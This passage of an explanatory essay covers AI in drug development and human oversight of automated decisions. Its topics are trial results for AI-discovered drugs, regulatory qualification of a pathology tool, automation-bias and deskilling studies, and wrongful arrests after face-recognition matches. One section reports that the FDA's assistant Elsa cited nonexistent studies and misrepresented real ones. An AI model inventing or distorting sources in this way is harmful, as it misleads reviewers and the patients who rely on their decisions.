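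The researchers changed the appearance of human blood-vessel cells by switching off CCM2, one of three genes whose loss causes the disease. They then added many known compounds and looked for any that made the cells look normal again. According to a grant summary on Grantome, they used machine learning to analyse the images. The best candidates went on to a test of how well a layer of cells acted as a barrier, and then to tests in mice. *Bringing CCM into a dish* reports that two compounds, vitamin D3 and tempol, passed all four stages of screening. Recursion developed tempol as REC-994.

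After a phase 1 trial in healthy volunteers, Recursion gave 62 patients either a placebo or 200 mg or 400 mg of the drug daily for a year. The primary endpoint was again safety. Recursion (2024) announced in September that the drug had met this endpoint and called the trial an "early proof-of-platform milestone". Scans suggested that the malformations were shrinking at the higher dose, but neither patients nor doctors had reported an improvement.

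Recursion (2025) presented the details the following February. The malformations had shrunk in 10 of 20 patients on 400 mg (50%) and 5 of 18 on placebo (28%). The difference in average volume had a p-value of 0.449, meaning that a drug with no effect would produce a difference at least that large about 45% of the time. The company also saw a trend towards better everyday functioning at 400 mg, but those patients had started out more disabled than the placebo group, so they had more room to improve even without the drug. Recursion said that the trial was too small to establish whether the drug worked.

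The useful evidence came from an extension of the trial, which most patients joined and in which those who had taken the placebo switched to 400 mg. If the drug worked, they should have begun to improve. According to Recursion (2025), they showed no promising trend, and patients who had taken 400 mg throughout became indistinguishable from untreated ones. The company ended development in May 2025. It told patients, in a statement on the Alliance to Cure Cavernous Malformation's *Recursion's REC-994* (2025) page, that the early trends had not lasted.

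The image analysis may have been perfectly accurate about the cells, but Tempol could make them look healthy in a dish and still fail to shrink a malformation in a person's brain. Neither a better image classifier nor a second opinion from a biologist would have revealed that.

On the same day, Recursion said it would look for another company to take over REC-3964, a drug against the gut infection *C. difficile*, because existing treatments had brought recurrence down to about 5% and few patients needed a new one. This decision was an evaluation in the strict sense, because it didn't depend on whether the drug worked.

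### What the success rates can tell

Individual cases can't show whether AI picks better candidates on average. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) gives the first systematic count of trial results for molecules from companies built around AI. In phase 1, 21 of 24 molecules succeeded (88%), well above the historical industry average. In phase 2, 4 of 10 succeeded (40%), which is about average.

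With so few molecules, the 95% intervals are wide, from 69% to 96% for phase 1 and from 17% to 69% for phase 2. The phase 1 result could reflect a real strength, since software can screen out molecules that the body absorbs badly or that hit the wrong proteins. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients. These figures provide no evidence that AI has made that easier to predict, but they don't rule out a large improvement.

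The count also depends on the definition of success. Rentosertib and REC-994 both met their phase 2 primary endpoint, which was safety. Counting both as successes would raise the phase 2 score to 6 of 12. If success requires moving on to the next phase, only rentosertib counts, and the score is 5 of 12. REC-3964 is similarly hard to classify because a company dropped it for commercial reasons, not because of a bad result.

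Selection is a bigger problem than definitions. AI companies may choose well-understood targets, as Nimbus did with TYK2, or old compounds with a known safety record, and either choice improves the odds of success even if the software is no better. A young company that needs investors also has reasons to move a mediocre candidate forward. A fair comparison would match each AI-derived molecule with a conventional one that had a similar target, disease and starting point. It would need nearly 400 molecules in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in phase 2 success from 40% to 50%.

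### AIM-NASH and outcomes that experts score

Trial results depend more on opinion when an expert has to judge the outcome. Metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis (MASH, formerly NASH) is a disease in which a fatty liver becomes inflamed and scarred. In MASH trials, doctors usually take a small piece of liver before and after treatment, and pathologists grade each sample for fat, inflammation, swollen cells and scarring.

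Specialists often disagree when they grade the same liver biopsy. In *Suboptimal reliability of liver biopsy evaluation has implications for randomized clinical trials*, Davison and colleagues (2020) had three specialists grade the same biopsies. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.61 for fat, 0.52 for swollen cells, 0.48 for scarring and 0.33 for inflammation.

Disagreement of this kind can hide a drug that works. Suppose a drug clears the disease in 30% of patients and a placebo in 10%, but the pathologist classifies only 80% of biopsies correctly. The trial will then record success in

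The result is 38% of patients on the drug (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) and 26% on the placebo (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2).

The gap has shrunk from 20 percentage points to 12, and the trial would need about four times as many patients to detect it equally reliably.

AIM-NASH, from the American company PathAI, grades a scanned liver biopsy, and a pathologist then looks at the slide and accepts or rejects the scores. In *Clinical validation of an AI-based pathology tool for scoring of metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis*, Pulaski and colleagues (2025) compared pathologists' scores, with and without the software, to those of an expert panel at several sites. Pathologists using the software were more accurate on inflammation and swollen cells, and their accuracy on fat and scarring was not worse by more than a preset margin. The software was also more consistent than pathologists when regrading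 the same biopsy.

The software's consistency is valuable in a trial, but it can also mean repeating the same mistake every time. Comparing its grades with a panel's is not an independent test, as counting deaths would be, because the panel consists of more pathologists. Gitau (2026) makes this point about bone marrow cells in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, where borderline cases are judgement calls and a majority vote hides the disagreement. A high score against such a panel shows that the software has learned a professional standard. To find out whether its grades measure the disease, researchers would have to test how well they predict liver failure and death years later.

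The European Medicines Agency (EMA) qualified AIM-NASH in March 2025, meaning that it accepts the tool's results as scientific evidence for a stated purpose. The agency concluded that one pathologist verifying the software's scores gives less variable results than the usual consensus of three. The opinion covers a fixed version of the model, and a major change would need a new qualification. The FDA qualified AIM-NASH in December 2025, making it the first AI tool in the FDA's qualification programme for drug development. Both agencies leave the pathologist responsible for the final score and rely on them to reject bad scores, but people who see a machine's answer first often follow it.

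### How much evidence a model needs

Most models in drug development never go through qualification. In January 2025 the FDA published a draft framework for judging them, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Drug and Biological Products*. It asks whether a model is credible for a particular *context of use*, meaning the specific job it does and how people will use its output, and sets out seven steps:

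1. State the question the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use.
3. Assess the risk of relying on the model.
4. Plan how to establish its credibility.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for that use.

The third step assesses the model's risk, which determines how much evidence the company has to supply. Risk depends on how much the decision rests on the model compared with other evidence (the model's influence) and on how serious a wrong decision would be. In one of the FDA's examples, a model predicts which trial participants have a low risk of a life-threatening reaction and can go home after a dose instead of staying under observation. Its influence and the possible harm are both high. In another, a model checks the volume of liquid in vials of an injected drug. A wrong volume could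 also hurt someone, but staff measure a sample of the vials separately, so the model has less influence and the overall risk is lower.

If a model is inadequate, the company can add other evidence to reduce the model's influence, test the model more thoroughly, or use it differently. The draft doesn't cover AI that only helps to discover drugs. This boundary is sensible because a trial will expose a bad molecule wherever it came from, whereas a model that selects the patients or measures the outcome can distort the trial itself.

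The framework was still a draft in January 2026, when the FDA and the EMA jointly published ten principles for good AI practice in drug development. Like the draft, the principles emphasize risk and a clear context of use. They add that developers should monitor a model throughout its life and explain its limits in plain language. The principles are broad and, unlike the draft, don't set out the steps for a company to justify a particular model.

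### Errors in the FDA's own assistant

In June 2025 the FDA introduced Elsa, a language model that helps its employees read, write and summarise documents. The following month CNN reported, in *FDA’s artificial intelligence is supposed to revolutionize drug approvals. It’s making up nonexistent studies*, that employees had seen Elsa cite studies that don't exist and misrepresent real ones. Some said they had to check so much of its work that it saved them little time.

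The agency's commissioner at the time, Marty Makary, told CNN that he had not heard those specific concerns and that staff did not have to use Elsa. The agency's head of AI, Jeremy Walsh, acknowledged that Elsa could make things up, as other language models can. The employees' accounts don't include a measured error rate, so they don't show how often Elsa does this.

A reviewer can catch an invented study by searching for it, but has to read the original study to catch a misrepresentation. Omissions are even harder to catch, as they are in drafted planning reports. If a summary of a 2,000-page application leaves out three cases of liver failure and reviewers never see them, even a carefully run trial will not protect patients from that harm.

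## Over-reliance, under-reliance and loss of skill

The FDA employees who found invented studies in Elsa's answers were still checking its work. People often stop checking a tool that is usually right, and they sometimes abandon a good tool after one bad mistake. Over time, people who rely on a tool may also lose the ability to do the work without it.

### Two errors, and a habit that isn't one

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In a *commission error*, someone acts on a wrong output. For example, a planning officer might refuse an extension because the software's draft cites a tree order that doesn't exist. In an *omission error*, someone misses a problem because the software didn't flag it, as when airport officers missed bombs that the software hadn't marked.

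The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated two forms of over-reliance in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Participants did a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually but not always right. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to announce, and followed its advice when it contradicted other instruments that they knew to be reliable. People without the aid did better on the monitoring part of the task.

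*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports that failures in the Patriot missile's automated tracking and identification system contributed to two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. It adds that the operators' organisation routinely defaulted to the automatic settings.

A person can follow a wrong output without being biased. Suppose a person is right in 70% of cases alone, a model is right in 90%, and their errors are unrelated. Someone who always follows the model swaps a right answer for a wrong one in 7% of cases (0.7 × 0.1) and a wrong answer for a right one in 27% (0.3 × 0.9). Accuracy rises from 70% to 90%, so always following the model is sensible for a person who cannot tell which outputs are wrong. It becomes automation bias if the person could have spotted some of the wrong outputs with reasonable effort and didn't try.

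The opposite mistake is *algorithm aversion*, rejecting a model's advice despite good evidence that it is better than one's own judgement. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey gave it that name in 2015. In their experiments, people who had watched an algorithm forecast and err were less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. They lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake. An airport officer who dismisses alarms after hundreds of false ones is at least responding to a real false-alarm rate, but a single error is very little evidence of whether a tool is better than the alternative.

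Under-reliance can also be deadly. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output.

### Pathologists and a ten-second countdown

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience. The experts estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test on a sample with too few tumour cells can miss a mutation. Two weeks later the experts judged the same images again, this time with an estimate from an AI model. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second time limit. The model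 was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others.

The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one common kind of genetic test. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with the model's help, an expert had been right without the model but then followed it to the wrong side. The researchers report this 7% as the rate of automation bias, and it is close to the 6% to 11% that an earlier review found in other medical fields.

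As the example above shows, a sensible policy could also produce the 7%, so that figure has to be compared with the gains. The experts switched from a wrong answer to the model's right one in only 29 cases, or 5%. On the decision that matters to the laboratory, following the model therefore did slightly more harm than good, although a difference of nine cases could easily be due to chance. The average error still fell, as the table shows.

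| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without the model, in percentage points | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with the model | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Right answers lost to wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those lost cases | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Weight on the expert's own first estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Weight on the model's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |

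Time pressure did not make experts abandon right answers more often. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that it made these mistakes more severe, because the average error in those cases rose from 19.4 to 27.8 points. But the rise may be due to chance, since each group had only 19 cases and the errors within each group varied widely. An approximate 95% interval for the difference runs from −4 to 21 points.

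The last two rows of the table measure *anchoring*, the tendency of a judgement to stay close to a number that someone has just seen. Researchers often express it as the weight of advice,

w = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

An expert who first estimates 20%, sees the model's estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it fully.

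Some anchoring is rational. If two estimates have unrelated errors and neither is systematically too high or too low, the most accurate combination gives the advice a weight of

w = σ²_own / (σ²_own + σ²_advice),

where σ is the typical size of each one's errors. Equally good estimates should get equal weight. If the model's typical error is half the expert's, its estimate should get 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. The experts' overall weight of 0.44 is therefore reasonable on average. The trouble is that they needed to give the model a lot of weight on some images and hardly any on others. They did give it less when its estimate was worse than their own, but it still pulled them in the wrong direction.

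These weights are hard to interpret because the experts always judged the images alone first and then with the model, and no control group judged them twice without it. People who repeat an estimate after two weeks rarely give the same number, so an expert might have moved from 23% to 27% without any help. A second look may also bring the expert closer to the truth, and therefore closer to an accurate model, even if the expert ignores the model's advice. A control group would have shown how much of the change was due to the advice.

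More experienced experts relied less on the model. The estimated weight given to the model fell by 0.06 for each step up a four-step scale of experience, though only two participants were on the lowest step. Rosbach and colleagues point out that experience could also lead people to ignore good advice.

### Friend or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn ran a much larger experiment, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with seven or ten seconds for each image. They gave an answer, usually saw a suggestion from a supposed teammate, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the teammate was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone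 extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its suggestion was right.

People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with a suggestion. There were only two possible answers and half of the suggestions were wrong, so the suggestion differed from people's own answer about half of the time. People therefore switched to the suggested answer in nearly half of these disagreements.

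How often people switched after advice from the AI depended on their background in AI, which the researchers measured by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience of use. The estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as people who know a little about a subject overestimating their knowledge. Switching also depended on skill at the task. People who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time after advice from the AI, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score.

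The experiment is better evidence about who follows a machine's suggestions than about who over-relies on them. Half of the suggestions were right, so switching to one does not in itself show automation bias. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, when guessing would have given 2.5, and someone whose own answer is close to a guess loses little by switching to that of a well-tested aid.

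The follow-up by Kahn and colleagues measured errors directly. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with the 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could verify the answer from the image, the survey group followed wrong AI advice an estimated 18% of the time and the cadets 8%. These estimates are adjusted for differences such as sex, age and practice scores.

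Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected right advice in about 45% of trials, much more often than they followed wrong advice (9% for the public and 4% for the cadets). Their counts cast doubt on this. The 702 participants each had five easier rounds, with AI advice in four ninths of the rounds, so the expected total with advice is 1,560. The published figure is 1,592, so it seems to include rounds in which the advice merely confirmed the person's earlier answer. Advice was right in about 800 of these rounds, and the researchers recorded 718 "rejections", but many of those people probably had the right answer from the start and had nothing to reject. The real rate of algorithm aversion in this experiment is therefore unknown.

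### What the International AI Safety Report concludes

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) review the wider evidence in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with guidance from more than 100 experts. They conclude that automation bias persists with newer AI tools, and that its size varies with the task, the interface and whether people are held accountable for the result. In one randomised experiment they cite, 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. Participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and those who liked AI corrected fewer than those who did not. In another experiment, people who wrote with a chatbot's help moved towards the opinions the chatbot expressed, both in the text and in their own views.

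Bengio and colleagues are more cautious about lasting effects. A survey of 666 people found that heavy users of AI tools rated their own critical thinking lower, but the survey can't show which came first, and people may misjudge their own thinking. Because there is little long-term research and outside researchers have limited access to usage data, it is hard to tell a short adjustment to a new tool from a permanent change in how someone works.

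### Bainbridge's argument

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic reason to expect a permanent change in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Her argument has four premises:

1. Designers automate the tasks they understand well enough to specify, which are mostly the routine ones, and leave the rest to a person.
2. The person's main job becomes watching the machine and taking over when it fails.
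3. Skills fade without use, and someone who only watches also has a poorer idea of what the process is doing at any moment.
4. The cases that come back to the person are the ones the machine could not handle, and these need more skill than the routine ones did.

Good automation therefore leaves people least prepared when they are most needed. Bainbridge added that the first operators of an automated plant still have the skills they learned by running it manually, but their successors may never acquire them. An organisation could therefore go many years without noticing a problem.

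The second premise has held up well, since people are bad at watching for rare events, as airport screeners show. The first is weaker today because machine learning can also take over difficult tasks that nobody knows how to specify. But a deferral rule makes the fourth true by design, since it sends people the cases where the model is most likely to fail.

Even if all four premises are true, automation can still be worthwhile. Suppose a machine takes over 950 of 1,000 cases, all routine, and raises accuracy on them from 97% to 99%, which prevents 19 errors. If the person's accuracy on the other 50 falls from 80% to 70% for lack of practice, that adds five errors. The organisation is worse off only if an error in a hard case does more than 3.8 times as much harm as one in a routine case, which may well be true in an aircraft.

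### Colonoscopy without the software

The third premise, that skills fade, is the easiest to test. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when doctors get used to this software and then work without it.

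They looked back at the records of four Polish centres that had introduced the software at the end of 2021. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, they compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. In all there were 1,443 examinations by 19 experienced doctors. Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The fall was 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 10.5. (The International AI Safety Report gives it as "6%", but relative to the starting rate it was 21%.)

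Rogelberg (2025) reported in Fortune that Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, was surprised by the result and suspected that over-reliance was part of the cause. But the researchers had not randomly assigned doctors or centres to get the software, so something else may have changed at the same time. *Augmentation or erosion?* mentions the season, the mix of patients and a general trend as possible explanations. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. The researchers still found an effect after adjusting for differences between patients, which makes patient mix a less likely explanation but doesn't address the season or a general trend.

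The researchers also told The Hospitalist that the fall was larger at centres with higher starting rates, and took this to mean that even highly skilled doctors are affected. Chance could also explain the pattern. A centre with an unusually high rate over three months has probably had some luck, and its rate will tend to fall in the next three months even if nothing else changes.

Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have become used to waiting for a mark on the screen and searched less carefully when none appeared. HMP Global Learning Network quotes Budzyń and colleagues as concluding that AI had "a negative effect on endoscopist behaviour", which covers both possibilities. The difference matters because a doctor can change a habit in days but may need months of training to regain a skill.

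If the fall is real, its importance depends on how often doctors work without the software. Let q be the share of examinations with it. To keep the overall rate at 28.4%, the rate in those examinations must be at least

28.4 + 6.0 × (1 − q) / q.

A centre that uses the software for half of its patients would need a rate of 34.4% with it, and one that uses it for 90% would need only 29.1%. But the second centre would be worse affected if the software broke down.

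The study is also only a partial test of Bainbridge's argument. The doctors still moved the camera and watched the screen in every examination, so the software did not take over routine cases. The study measured how well the doctors did with ordinary patients, not unusually hard ones.

There is little follow-up evidence, and *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct study of skill loss from medical AI. A prospective Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, addresses the same question in doctors with different levels of experience. Its main measure is the share of examinations that find a polyp 5 mm or larger, which Norway's quality registry uses as a convenient substitute for the adenoma rate.

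Trainees may even benefit from the software. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared doctors who had trained with and without it, and concluded that training with it improved the quality of their later examinations. This runs against Bainbridge's worry about the next generation, but is plausible because a mark on the screen can teach a beginner what to look for. However, the study covered only six doctors, so differences in talent could explain the result.

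### Remedies and their costs

A person who has to record an answer before seeing the advice can't simply adopt it. But deciding first doesn't prevent automation bias. Everyone in the aircraft experiments decided first, and some still followed wrong advice that they could have checked. In the diagnosis trial described earlier, clinicians who went first gained no more from the AI than those who saw its answer first. Deciding first can also entrench a wrong answer, as it may have done with the radiologists who kept their own wrong readings of knee scans after seeing the right one. It also uses up most of the time that a drafting tool would save.

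**Explanations.** The pathologists saw the cells the model had detected and examples of its reasoning, but still abandoned some correct answers. Rosbach and colleagues suspect that this display increased the pathologists' trust in the model. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too demanding encouraged misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI. Across the experiments that Berger and colleagues re-analysed, explanations were associated with better results only where people also got feedback. An explanation is most useful when it gives people something to check. For example, outlined cells let an expert check whether the model has mistaken inflamed tissue for tumour, although ten seconds may not be long enough to do so.

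**Stated confidence.** Telling people how well tested an aid is takes almost no time, but it has a small effect. In the nine-country experiment, the label "extensive testing" raised switching to the AI's answer by about 1.7 percentage points. The cadets responded more strongly, switching in 8.5% of rounds with a well-tested aid and 4.6% with one still in testing, while the young people in the comparison group hardly distinguished between the two (11.7% and 11.4%). Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. That would be true in real life, but in the experiment both kinds of aid were right equally often, so heeding the label did not help anyone find the right answer. A reliable confidence score for each case could help more.

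The cadets' lower error rate is encouraging because West Point teaches all of them about AI and its responsible use, but they also differed from the public in other ways. They got 77% of practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public, and took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did. The researchers adjusted for practice scores but say they can't prove training was the cause. A short course could backfire if the pattern in the nine countries is causal, since people there with a little knowledge of AI switched their answers more than people with none.

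Training people on a tool's known errors could help give them accurate expectations of how it performs, which Bengio and colleagues recommend. They also note that people's first experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later. However, Dietvorst's experiments suggest that people who see a tool fail may reject it altogether. To reduce this risk, trainers could show the tool's errors alongside a representative number of its right answers and the errors people make without it. None of the studies here measured the effect of doing so.

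Bengio and colleagues mention "reliance drills", in which an organisation plants errors in an AI system's advice to test whether staff notice them. Airports already do something similar with projected test images, though the evidence that such tests improve detection comes mainly from experiments in which students searched for letters. A review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, reports that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied, which is a reason to think drills could help. Drills take working time, however, and staff who meet too many planted errors may start to reject good advice.

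Without the countdown, the pathologists were slightly more accurate and gave the model less weight. But they lost just as many right answers, so more time alone is unlikely to solve the problem. It is also expensive, since doubling the time for each case doubles the hours of expert work a department needs. A cheaper measure is to make corrections easier, because the 2,784 people in the labelling experiment corrected less when correcting took more effort. For example, if an officer can accept a draft with one click but has to fill in a form to change it, the organisation can simplify the form.

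Regular practice without the tool is the obvious protection against loss of skill, but it gives up any benefit the tool would have brought in those cases. The Polish study gives a reason to doubt that practice is enough. After the software arrived, the centres randomly assigned examinations to be done with or without it, so the doctors still worked unaided regularly, yet their unaided detection rate fell. If it fell because they had got used to waiting for the software's marks, they may have needed feedback on what they were missing as well as practice. A hospital could test this by giving a random selection of its doctors their unaided detection rate each month and comparing them with the rest.

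## Nominal oversight and responsibility for the decision

*Nominal oversight* is oversight by a person who has formal authority but lacks the time, information or power to change the outcome. A doctor who relies on software during a colonoscopy has far more control, because they still hold the camera and can search wherever they like. When oversight is nominal, the organisation has a sign-off but no effective check on the machine's output, and the person who signed may be blamed for an error they had no real chance of preventing.

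### Four conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) assumes that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk. It concludes that the overseer must meet four conditions: causal power, epistemic access (adequate knowledge), self-control and fitting intentions. Most examples in the table's last column are adapted from this paper.

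| Condition | What the person needs | How someone can lack it and still sign |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | A way to change the outcome | The stop button doesn't work, or the time for a veto runs out before anyone could use it |
| Adequate knowledge | Enough understanding of the case, the system and the effects of stepping in | A planning officer approves a draft that leaves out a tree order |
| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive | Someone watches a fleet of driverless cars for hours and their mind wanders |
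| Fitting intentions | The will to reduce the risk | A hiring manager who is supposed to correct unfair rankings also has to invite only the top-ranked candidates |

Oversight fails if any one of these is missing, so a remedy has to supply the one that is. A better explanation of the output won't help an officer whose objections have no effect, nor will a stop button help one who can't tell when to press it. Sterz and colleagues expect people to pay more attention when they must justify their decisions, but someone who has to file a report after every override may let a doubtful output stand.

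In this account, a person with causal power, adequate knowledge and self-control is morally responsible for the result, and an effective overseer is a responsible person who also wants to do the job properly. Signing off on a decision is therefore not enough to make someone responsible for it. The definition seems too lenient on officials who lack knowledge because they never bothered to look. Read literally, it excuses them, but most people would blame them for not looking.

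### From a surveillance image to an arrest

Police use of face recognition shows how several people can approve an outcome without anyone properly checking it. The software compares a photo of an unknown face with a database and returns a list of similar faces as candidates. Police departments often call a match a lead, meaning a reason to investigate someone but not to arrest them. An arrest requires *probable cause*, enough evidence to reasonably believe that the person committed a crime.

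Robert Dillon's case shows what can happen between the match and the arrest. Much of the account comes from the lawsuit he filed in June 2026 and his lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), so it gives his side of the dispute.

Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, a man reportedly tried to lure a girl out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. WUWF's *How an AI facial recognition tool* (2026) reports that police collected the security footage the next day and sent it to neighbouring agencies. The Jacksonville sheriff's office ran an image through a search system operated by another Florida sheriff. Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition* reports that this system held tens of millions of mug shots and driving-licence photos at its peak. The system listed Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away, as a 93%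 match.

An officer phoned Dillon in December. Dillon denied any involvement and described a scar running from his hairline to his nose. When he later called two police departments to follow up, staff told him the first call sounded like a hoax. A restaurant employee picked Dillon's photo out of a line-up, the lead investigator applied for a warrant, and a judge approved it. In August 2024 officers arrested Dillon at home in front of his wife and held him overnight. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

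The table lists the checks that could have cleared him. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) is the source for the omissions from the warrant application.

| Check | What happened, according to Dillon's side |
|---|---|
| Image quality | The footage was grainy, but the warrant application didn't mention this |
| Licence-plate readers | They had not recorded his vehicles in the county around that date, and the application left this out |
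| Witness's account | An employee called the suspect a "regular", but the investigator didn't ask how a man living five hours away could be one |
| Interview | The application left out Dillon's denial and his distinctive features |
| Line-up | The witness saw a man whom the software had selected for his resemblance to the suspect |
| Judge's review | The judge saw the evidence against Dillon but not the evidence for him |

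The face-search match biased the line-up. In a passage quoted in Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026), the ACLU explains that a face search is designed to find people who look like the offender, so even an innocent candidate will resemble the offender. The other people in the line-up are chosen to resemble the candidate, not the offender. The witness is therefore likely to pick the candidate, and police may take this as independent confirmation of the match.

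The software's score measures resemblance, not the probability of guilt. Suppose a search covers 20 million people, and the software gives a very high score to one stranger in a million. About 20 innocent people will score that high. Even if the offender is in the database and scores as high, a candidate chosen at random from these 21 has less than a 5% chance of being guilty.

Suppose a witness picks the real offender from a line-up 60% of the time and an unrelated innocent suspect 10% of the time. A pick then multiplies the odds of guilt by six, from 1:20 to 6:20, which raises the probability from about 5% to about 23%. But if the witness picks an innocent lookalike 40% of the time, the odds rise only by half, and the probability reaches only about 7%. If the offender isn't in the database, every candidate is innocent, however confident the witness is.

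Under the four conditions, the judge was a nominal overseer, who could refuse the warrant but lacked the facts that would have justified refusing. But if Dillon's account is correct, the investigator knew about the plate search and the denial and had every opportunity to stop.

### Policies that called a match a lead

A police detective's department had a policy that a face-recognition match could not establish probable cause without further investigation, but the policy didn't protect Alain Vizcay Osorio. Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana* recounts the facts as Osorio pleaded them. In August 2024 a man tried to cash a suspect cheque in Florence, Kentucky, and the detective put his image through face-recognition software. The detective settled on Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and wrote in the criminal complaint that he had found the photo using "investigative tools".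 Officers arrested Osorio in January 2025, and prosecutors dropped the case in May, after he showed that he had been at work in Nebraska.

On 6 November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit against the detective. He ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The ruling lets the case continue but doesn't establish that Osorio's account is true. Other courts may not penalise police for concealing a match. In an Ohio case, the ACLU argued that a detective had concealed the use of face recognition, but an appeals court reversed an order suppressing the evidence, according to ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)*.

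Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent nearly six months in jail over bank thefts in North Dakota. McConvey (2026), in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, reports her claim that police treated a facial recognition match as probable cause without corroborating it. According to her lawsuit, as described in Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, police in neighbouring West Fargo reviewed the same match and declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it, while Fargo police went ahead. If this is accurate, the difference lay in how the two departments handled the same software output.

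At least 16 wrongful arrests are known to have followed a face-recognition match, according to Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, quoted by Attack of the Fanboy in September 2026. The ACLU had counted at least 15 in June. The true number is probably higher, because a case comes to light only if someone finds out that police used the software, and an ACLU lawyer says that officers sometimes avoid recording it. Phil Mayor, another ACLU lawyer, told Insurance Journal (2024) that people facing both a match and a line-up identification often come under pressure to plead guilty, which could hide more errors. An error rate can't be calculated from these counts, because they leave out the total number of searches and the matches that police investigated and dropped.

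The most detailed reforms are in Detroit, where police had arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches he had not stolen. White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, reports that the city agreed to pay him $300,000 and change its practice. ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy* reports that police may no longer arrest anyone solely because of a facial recognition match, or because of a line-up that directly follows one. They may not hold a line-up based only on a match. ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* adds that examiners must tell detectives, courts and lawyers about anything that made a search less reliable. The city will review its cases from 2017 to 2023, and a federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

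The line-up rule is the most important of these changes because it addresses the contaminated check. Detroit had already tried adding signatures, with police telling Michigan Public (*It didn't make sense at all*, 2024) that they introduced three independent sign-offs after the Williams case. Three people who compare the same two photos will see the same resemblance and can easily make the same mistake. Metro Times reports that wrongful arrests still occurred under newer rules that allowed a match only as a tip.

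Elsewhere, reform depends on local policy. The Kentucky League of Cities (2025) offers its members a template policy under which a match alone does not establish probable cause. Florence already had such a rule when its detective sought Osorio's arrest.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm even when officials mean well. For *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policy documents from around the world. His argument runs roughly as follows:

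1. Governments may use flawed algorithms on condition that a person oversees them.
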